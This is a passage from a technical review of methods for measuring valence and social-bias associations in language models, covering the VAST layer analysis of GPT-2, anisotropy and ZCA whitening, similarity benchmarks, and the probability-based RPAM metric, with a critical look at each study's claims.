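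Averaging a word's vectors across contexts mixes its senses, as a static vector does, so the flower *rose* and the verb *rose* share one vector. CEAT uses a vector from a single context for each word in each sample, and the spread of its 10,000 results shows how much the measured association depends on context.

### Single words in GPT-2

In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used human ratings to check which vectors are worth measuring. Their Valence-Assessing Semantics Test applies ValNorm's method to language models by correlating words' SC-WEAT effect sizes with human valence ratings.

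They placed the words in four kinds of context: a random Reddit comment, the neutral sentence "This is …", a sentence that matched the word's rating, and one that contradicted it. A highly rated word, for example, got "It is very pleasant to think of …" in the matching version and "very unpleasant" in the contradictory one. The table shows the correlations with Bellezza's 399 ratings in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers:

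| Context | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comment | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Neutral sentence | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Matching sentence | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Contradictory sentence | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

In layer 8, the random, neutral and contradictory contexts gave correlations within 0.01 of each other, so the vectors there mainly reflect the word rather than its context. By layer 11, a contradictory sentence moves the score well away from the word's usual valence. In layer 12, which many studies use by default, the scores are poor in every context.

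Wolfe and Caliskan traced the collapse to eight of the 768 numbers in each vector. Those eight made up more than 80% of the vector's length. To correct for this, they subtracted the average vector, found the eight directions in which the vectors varied most, and removed each vector's component along them. This raised the correlation in the neutral sentence from 0.32 to 0.76. In layer 8, removing two directions gave a correlation of 0.87, about the same as the best static embeddings.

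They also report 0.90 for layer 8 with matching sentences, which they describe as better than the static result. But the human ratings determined which words got "very pleasant" and which got "very unpleasant", so the sentences already contained part of the answer. The fair comparison is 0.87.

The test works less well on words that GPT-2 breaks into pieces. On Warriner's longer list, these words reached a correlation of at most 0.46, compared with 0.70 for whole words, and using the last piece gave the best results. Split words are also rarer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity. This matters for tests of names because *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* found only five of the African American names from the 2017 tests in BERT's vocabulary of whole words.

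After the correction, eight of GPT-2's ten WEAT results moved in the stereotyped direction. Some of these results, especially those for names, depended on how many directions the researchers removed. The removed directions helped GPT-2 predict the next word's part of speech, so removing them gives a better measure of word meaning but leaves out some of what GPT-2 uses when it writes.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) scores a larger vocabulary by measuring how far a language model's vectors extend along a direction for valence. These scores correlate at 0.71 with human ratings of 44,728 words. The correlation for arousal is only 0.23, perhaps because how exciting a word is depends more on the situation.

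### How anisotropy distorts a score

Anisotropy is the crowding of vectors into a few directions. In the top layer of GPT-2, almost any two words have a cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever they mean.

A component that all vectors share does little harm to an effect size by itself. It pushes every cosine towards 1 and shrinks the differences between them, but dividing by the standard deviation restores the scale. The trouble comes from strong directions that vary from word to word for reasons unrelated to the test. Here is an invented example with three numbers per vector:

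| | Shared | Unrelated | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| Weapon | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Pleasant word | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Unpleasant word | 10 | −1 | −1 |

The instrument is on the pleasant side in the last column, but its cosine is 99/103.5 = 0.957 with the pleasant word and 101/103.5 = 0.976 with the unpleasant one. Its association score is therefore −0.02, while the weapon's is +0.02. The unrelated number reverses the result because it is larger than the valence number and happens to shift the score in the opposite direction.

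If the instrument had 2 in the second column and the weapon −2, the unrelated number would inflate the difference instead. If that number varied at random within both groups, it would widen their spread and shrink the effect size. We therefore can't tell in advance whether anisotropy makes a published effect size too high or too low. The ML-EAT, which reports WEAT results at three levels, includes a check that flags highly anisotropic models, but it doesn't correct their scores.

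### Whitening

Ono and colleagues propose a correction that keeps every direction but gives them all equal weight. They use zero-phase component analysis (ZCA), one of several methods for "whitening" data:

1. Draw 100,000 samples from a reference text, in this case Wikipedia articles, and get the model's vectors for them. For static embeddings, use words from the vocabulary.
2. Calculate the average vector, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, a table of how much each number in the vectors varies and how it varies with the others.
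3. Replace each word's vector x with z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).
4. Run the ordinary WEAT on the new vectors.

The third step subtracts the average, which removes what all the vectors share. It then multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which divides the vector's component along each independent direction of variation by the standard deviation in that direction. This shrinks the strong directions and enlarges the weak ones. The researchers first add 0.001 to each variance to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Of the many transformations that would equalise the variances, ZCA moves the vectors least.

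In the invented example, suppose the standard deviation across the vocabulary is 4 for the unrelated number and 1 for valence. After whitening, the instrument becomes (−0.5, 1) and the pleasant word becomes (0.25, 1), and their cosine is 0.76. The instrument's association score rises from −0.02 to 1.52, so it now leans towards "pleasant".

The study covered seven models and the ten tests of 2017. Two of the models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training, called SimCSE, that tends to spread sentence vectors apart. The last column counts the tests, out of ten, that gained or lost significance:

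| Model | Mean cosine before | Mean cosine after | Tests that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 1 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 5 |
| SimCSE BERT | 0.386 | 0.001 | 4 |
| SimCSE RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.001 | 3 |

The mean cosines come from 2,000 randomly chosen vectors. They fall to nearly zero, which confirms that the method works as designed, but subtracting the average almost guarantees this result. The number of changed results doesn't very closely match how severe the anisotropy is, since RoBERTa had only one change and word2vec had three.

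In total, 22 of the 70 results changed: 12 lost significance and ten gained it. These are some of the largest shifts, with "n.s." for results that are not significant in the study's one-sided test:

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, flowers and insects | 0.25 (n.s.) | 1.13 |
| GPT-2, instruments and weapons | −0.87 (n.s.) | 1.05 |
| GPT-2, mental and physical disease | −0.01 (n.s.) | 1.55 |
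| GloVe, European and African American names | 0.95 | 0.24 (n.s.) |
| BERT, the same names | 0.55 | −0.30 (n.s.) |
| word2vec, mathematics and arts | 0.97 | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| SimCSE RoBERTa, instruments and weapons | 1.47 | 0.15 (n.s.) |

The first two rows support the correction. With it, GPT-2 produces the expected results for flowers and instruments. The sentences are the same before and after the correction, so the contexts can't explain the earlier failure. CEAT's low scores for GPT-2 probably had the same cause as that failure, which weakens the claim that GPT-2 was the least biased model.

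The last row supports the opposite conclusion. Whitening almost erased SimCSE RoBERTa's strong association of instruments with pleasantness. Ono and colleagues argue that an embedding without such a well-established association is probably distorted. By that reasoning, whitening probably distorted this one. The word2vec result is also a problem, because its vectors were hardly crowded before whitening.

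Whitening can do damage because it shrinks every strong direction in a vector space, including valence or gender if either is one of them. It also enlarges weak directions, which may contain mostly noise. The researchers did not test how much the results depend on the added 0.001 or on the choice of reference text.

Eight of the 12 results that lost significance are from tests of European and African American names. Four of those eight come from two models on the two tests with names from the hiring study. Those two tests seem to have used the same words, so their results aren't separate evidence of a pattern.

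### What the similarity benchmarks show

To find out whether whitened cosines are better in general, Ono and colleagues compared them with human judgments of similarity. WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 contain 353 and 999 pairs of words, and a third benchmark, STS-B, contains pairs of sentences. The rank correlations with people's ratings were as follows:

| Model | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
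| GloVe | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.297 → 0.380 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| BERT | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| SimCSE BERT | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| SimCSE RoBERTa | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.436 → 0.407 | 0.845 → 0.811 |

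The case for whitening is convincing for GPT-2, because its original cosines were nearly useless for judging how similar two words are and whitening corrected much of the problem. The benchmarks give no general reason to prefer the whitened scores for word2vec and the SimCSE models.

Even a large improvement on the benchmarks doesn't prove that a particular WEAT score is now correct. The benchmarks measure how well cosines rank many pairs of words, but an association score is a small difference between averages of cosines. For SimCSE RoBERTa, for example, the WordSim-353 result barely changed, while the effect size for instruments and weapons fell by 1.32.

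GloVe's result for names is the hardest to judge. Its benchmark results improved after whitening, so the fall from 0.95 to 0.24 may mean that the original score was inflated. Word frequency may have inflated it, because the African American names are rarer and Wolfe and Caliskan cite earlier work that linked the dominant directions in static embeddings to frequency. But whitening could also have removed a real association. Matching the names by frequency would help decide between these explanations, as would checking single-word scores against valence norms before and after whitening.

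Ono and colleagues did not compare the whitened scores with people's implicit associations or with the behaviour of finished software. They recommend reporting the original and whitened scores together, which is sensible while neither is clearly right. If the two conflict, the result depends on the choice of geometry and can't support a firm conclusion about the model.

### Word probabilities instead of cosines

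Language models are trained to predict words, so researchers can measure associations using the models' predictions instead of cosines. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* did this for BERT in 2019. To measure the association between *he* and *programmer*, the test hides the pronoun in "he is a programmer" and records the probability BERT gives *he*. It then hides *programmer* too and records the probability again. The logarithm of the first probability divided by the second shows how much the occupation raises or lowers the chance of *he*. Subtracting the same figure for *she* gives a gender score.

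All five associations tested this way were significant at the 1% level, while a WEAT on BERT's vectors found no significant associations. The difference is partly due to sample size. For European and African American names, the WEAT gave a larger effect size (1.00 against 0.89) but used only a few names.

Hodel and colleagues developed the idea further in July 2026 with the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM), for models that write text one word at a time. The target word t goes into a sentence such as "These words are associated: tulip and", and the model gives every possible next word a raw score, z. RPAM turns the scores of the attribute words into probabilities that add up to 1:

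p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / Σ_{u∈C} exp(z(u, t))

Here v is one attribute word and C is the set of attribute words from both poles. The single-word score, RPAM Valence, is the mean probability of the pleasant words minus the mean probability of the unpleasant ones. For a two-group test, these differences replace the association scores in the WEAT effect size.

When each pole has 25 words and the pleasant words together receive a share P of the probability, the unpleasant words receive 1 − P and the single-word score is (2P − 1)/25. The score therefore always lies between −0.04 and 0.04. For example, if the pleasant words receive 70% of the probability after *tulip*, its score is 0.4/25 = 0.016.

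Unlike the 2019 method, RPAM doesn't divide by how likely each word is in general. *Love*, for example, is probably a more likely next word than *diploma* after almost any target. If the pleasant list contains more of these generally likely words than the unpleasant list, neutral targets will score above zero. RPAM is therefore better for ranking words than for deciding which way one word leans. Hodel and colleagues avoided this problem when they used RPAM to classify film reviews as positive or negative, because they took the median score as the dividing line instead of zero.

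### How well RPAM agrees with people and with the model

The rank correlation between the scores for Bellezza's 399 words and the human ratings was 0.67 for GPT-2 and 0.70 to 0.71 for Mistral-7B and its chatbot version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Without the normalisation, the ordinary correlation for GPT-2 fell from 0.79 to −0.37, because the raw probabilities also depend on how likely the model is to continue with any word on the list.

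The wording of the sentence also affects the results. With a second template, designed for longer phrases, the rank correlation for Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from about 0.7 to 0.56. The researchers had tuned both templates on GPT-2 using human ratings and the 2017 word lists, so the GPT-2 results are not an independent test.

RPAM hasn't surpassed cosine-based scores taken from a well-chosen layer of GPT-2. Its ordinary correlations are 0.79 and 0.85 for the two templates, while VAST reached 0.87 in layer 8 with a neutral sentence. Hodel and colleagues report that RPAM beats the best earlier result for GPT-2, but they compare it with VAST's top-layer figure of 0.76. RPAM's advantage is that nobody has to choose a layer or decide how many directions to remove.

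RPAM also gave positive effect sizes for all ten WEAT tests in all three models. The researchers call this a 100% detection rate, but none of the tests is a control, so a method that always gave positive results would also score 100%.

To compare RPAM scores with a model's written answers, the researchers asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the pleasantness of each word from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the RPAM scores. The researchers see this as evidence that internal measurements can predict a model's output.

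The model's answers also correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, though, so Bellezza's list from 1986 predicts Mistral's answers better than RPAM does. After accounting for the human ratings, the correlation between RPAM and the model's answers (the partial correlation) is about 0.3, calculated from the published figures. RPAM therefore seems to pick up something specific to the model, but much less than one would expect from the correlation of 0.73.

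Asking a model directly works well for ordinary words, but a chatbot asked about social groups may refuse to answer or give a guarded reply. A probability measure could be useful for these groups. However, the comparison with written output covered only general words and film reviews, so it is still unclear whether RPAM predicts how a model writes about people.

### Which models these results cover

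The language models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and most of the versions tested have 90 to 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Mistral-7B, from 2023, has 7 billion. The 2025 study of five embedding models used more recent systems, but those produce vectors for comparing texts and don't generate text.

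The results therefore provide little evidence about today's strongest systems. The companies behind closed models generally don't release the internal vectors that whitening and VAST require, or the probabilities for every attribute word that RPAM requires. Hodel and colleagues suggest training an open copy to imitate a closed model and testing the copy, but its associations might differ from the original's. The methods can be run on larger open models. Until someone does that, a low score for GPT-2 or a high score for Mistral-7B doesn't show how strong the associations are in newer models.
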